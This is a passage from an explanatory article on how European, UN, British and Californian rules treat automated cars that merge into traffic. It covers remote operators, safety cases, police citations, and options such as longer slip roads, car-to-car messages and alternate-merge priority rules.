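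The regulation is much less flexible about lesser rules, since the vehicle must obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Koopman and Widen agree, and tell manufacturers who dislike a traffic law to lobby for a better one. US regulators had Tesla recall cars that rolled through stop signs. So the law is strictest about the trade-off that can be the least dangerous, such as putting a wheel over a line beside an empty lane. One reason for this strictness is that a company allowed to choose which laws to obey will sometimes choose badly, and others on the road can't predict its choices. A better solution is to write the exception into the law, for instance by letting any driver cross a solid line to pass an obstruction when the way is clear.

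### When the car asks a person

A slow car has time to get help from a remote operator. Under the European rules, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while it is standing still, but may not drive it. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place at up to 6 km/h. The automated system keeps control throughout, so this is the mild form of handover, which does not override the filter.

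At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres while a remote operator spends ten seconds looking at the camera images and deciding what to do. The operator can't help with a merge at that speed, except by choosing another route well in advance.

California's April 2026 rules allow both remote assistants, who advise the car, and remote drivers, who control it. The California State Assembly notes that taxi drivers may drive for at most 12 hours before a long break, while remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. Remote drivers may therefore be tired as well as working from a delayed picture, which weakens the case for relying on their judgement instead of a proof, even a proof with pessimistic assumptions.

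### What the newest rules leave open

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. One of the two regulations, Global Technical Regulation 26, leaves each country to decide how to write it into national law, and it doesn't change US law by itself. The other, UN Regulation 185, covers vehicle approval and isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and they can stop it only if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

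The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of the global regulation as requiring that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". That resembles the promise in RSS, which also covers causing a crash rather than being in one. But the draft sets no numerical limits and instead requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Both a formal envelope and crash statistics could form part of that argument.

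The UN rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance that an automated car may sometimes make other drivers slow down. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, joining from a slip road would count as normal interaction even though others have to adapt their speed. A manufacturer could cite guidance like this to defend an assertive merge, but the proposal includes no figure for how hard the other driver may have to brake.

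The European Commission has tightened the guarantee at very low speeds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, while other driverless vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The parking system may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid *all* collisions with anything in its path, without the exceptions that apply on the road. It must also pass tests in which another car claims the right of way where two lanes merge.

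This is reasonable, because hitting something in front is hard to justify when a car can stop within a few metres. Low speed is therefore a poor reason to weaken every part of an envelope. The car in the queue needs permission to come closer to another car and to rely on that car's driver to brake, but the envelope can still forbid it from driving into anyone.

California relies more on supervision. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit only if the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules don't define this term. Since July 2026, police have been able to send companies a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice has no set penalty, but according to KTVU, repeated or severe violations can lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit. Koopman told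 Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards.

The new restrictions could let regulators treat the two merges differently. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on speed, location, weather and fleet size. If a company's assertive software worked well in slow queues but badly on motorways, the department could restrict it to slow roads without taking the whole fleet out of service.

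To do that fairly, it would also need to know what problems caution causes. Companies now have to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, but not when a car blocks a lane for five minutes and then merges by itself. They also have to report hard braking, which would help reveal needless stops, but only for cars with a testing permit.

### Could better roads or messages remove the choice?

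A weaker guarantee is harder to justify if the problem can be solved another way. At 100 km/h, an extra 250 metres of slip road gives a merging car 9 more seconds to find a gap, and a traffic light on the ramp can release cars one at a time. These measures help human drivers too, but they don't create gaps in a motorway lane that is already full, and they can't be built everywhere two agents meet.

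Messages between cars can create gaps, as the extended version of RSS showed in simulation, but only if the neighbouring cars have the equipment. A car that merges at the speed of the traffic has the same few neighbours all the way along the ramp, so if one car in ten can answer and three are close enough to help, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the three can answer. The UN working group has listed connectivity and external signals for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so the new rules won't settle this soon.

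Clearer priority rules would be a cheaper option. Where a lane ends, German law requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the blocked cars in alternately. This gives a particular driver the duty to make room, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas could otherwise assign only to the group. It also makes it more reasonable for an automated car to expect a gap. But the rule doesn't apply to motorway slip roads, where traffic already on the motorway has priority, and no priority rule can shorten a car's stopping distance. The automated car also still needs a way to respond to a driver who ignores the rule.
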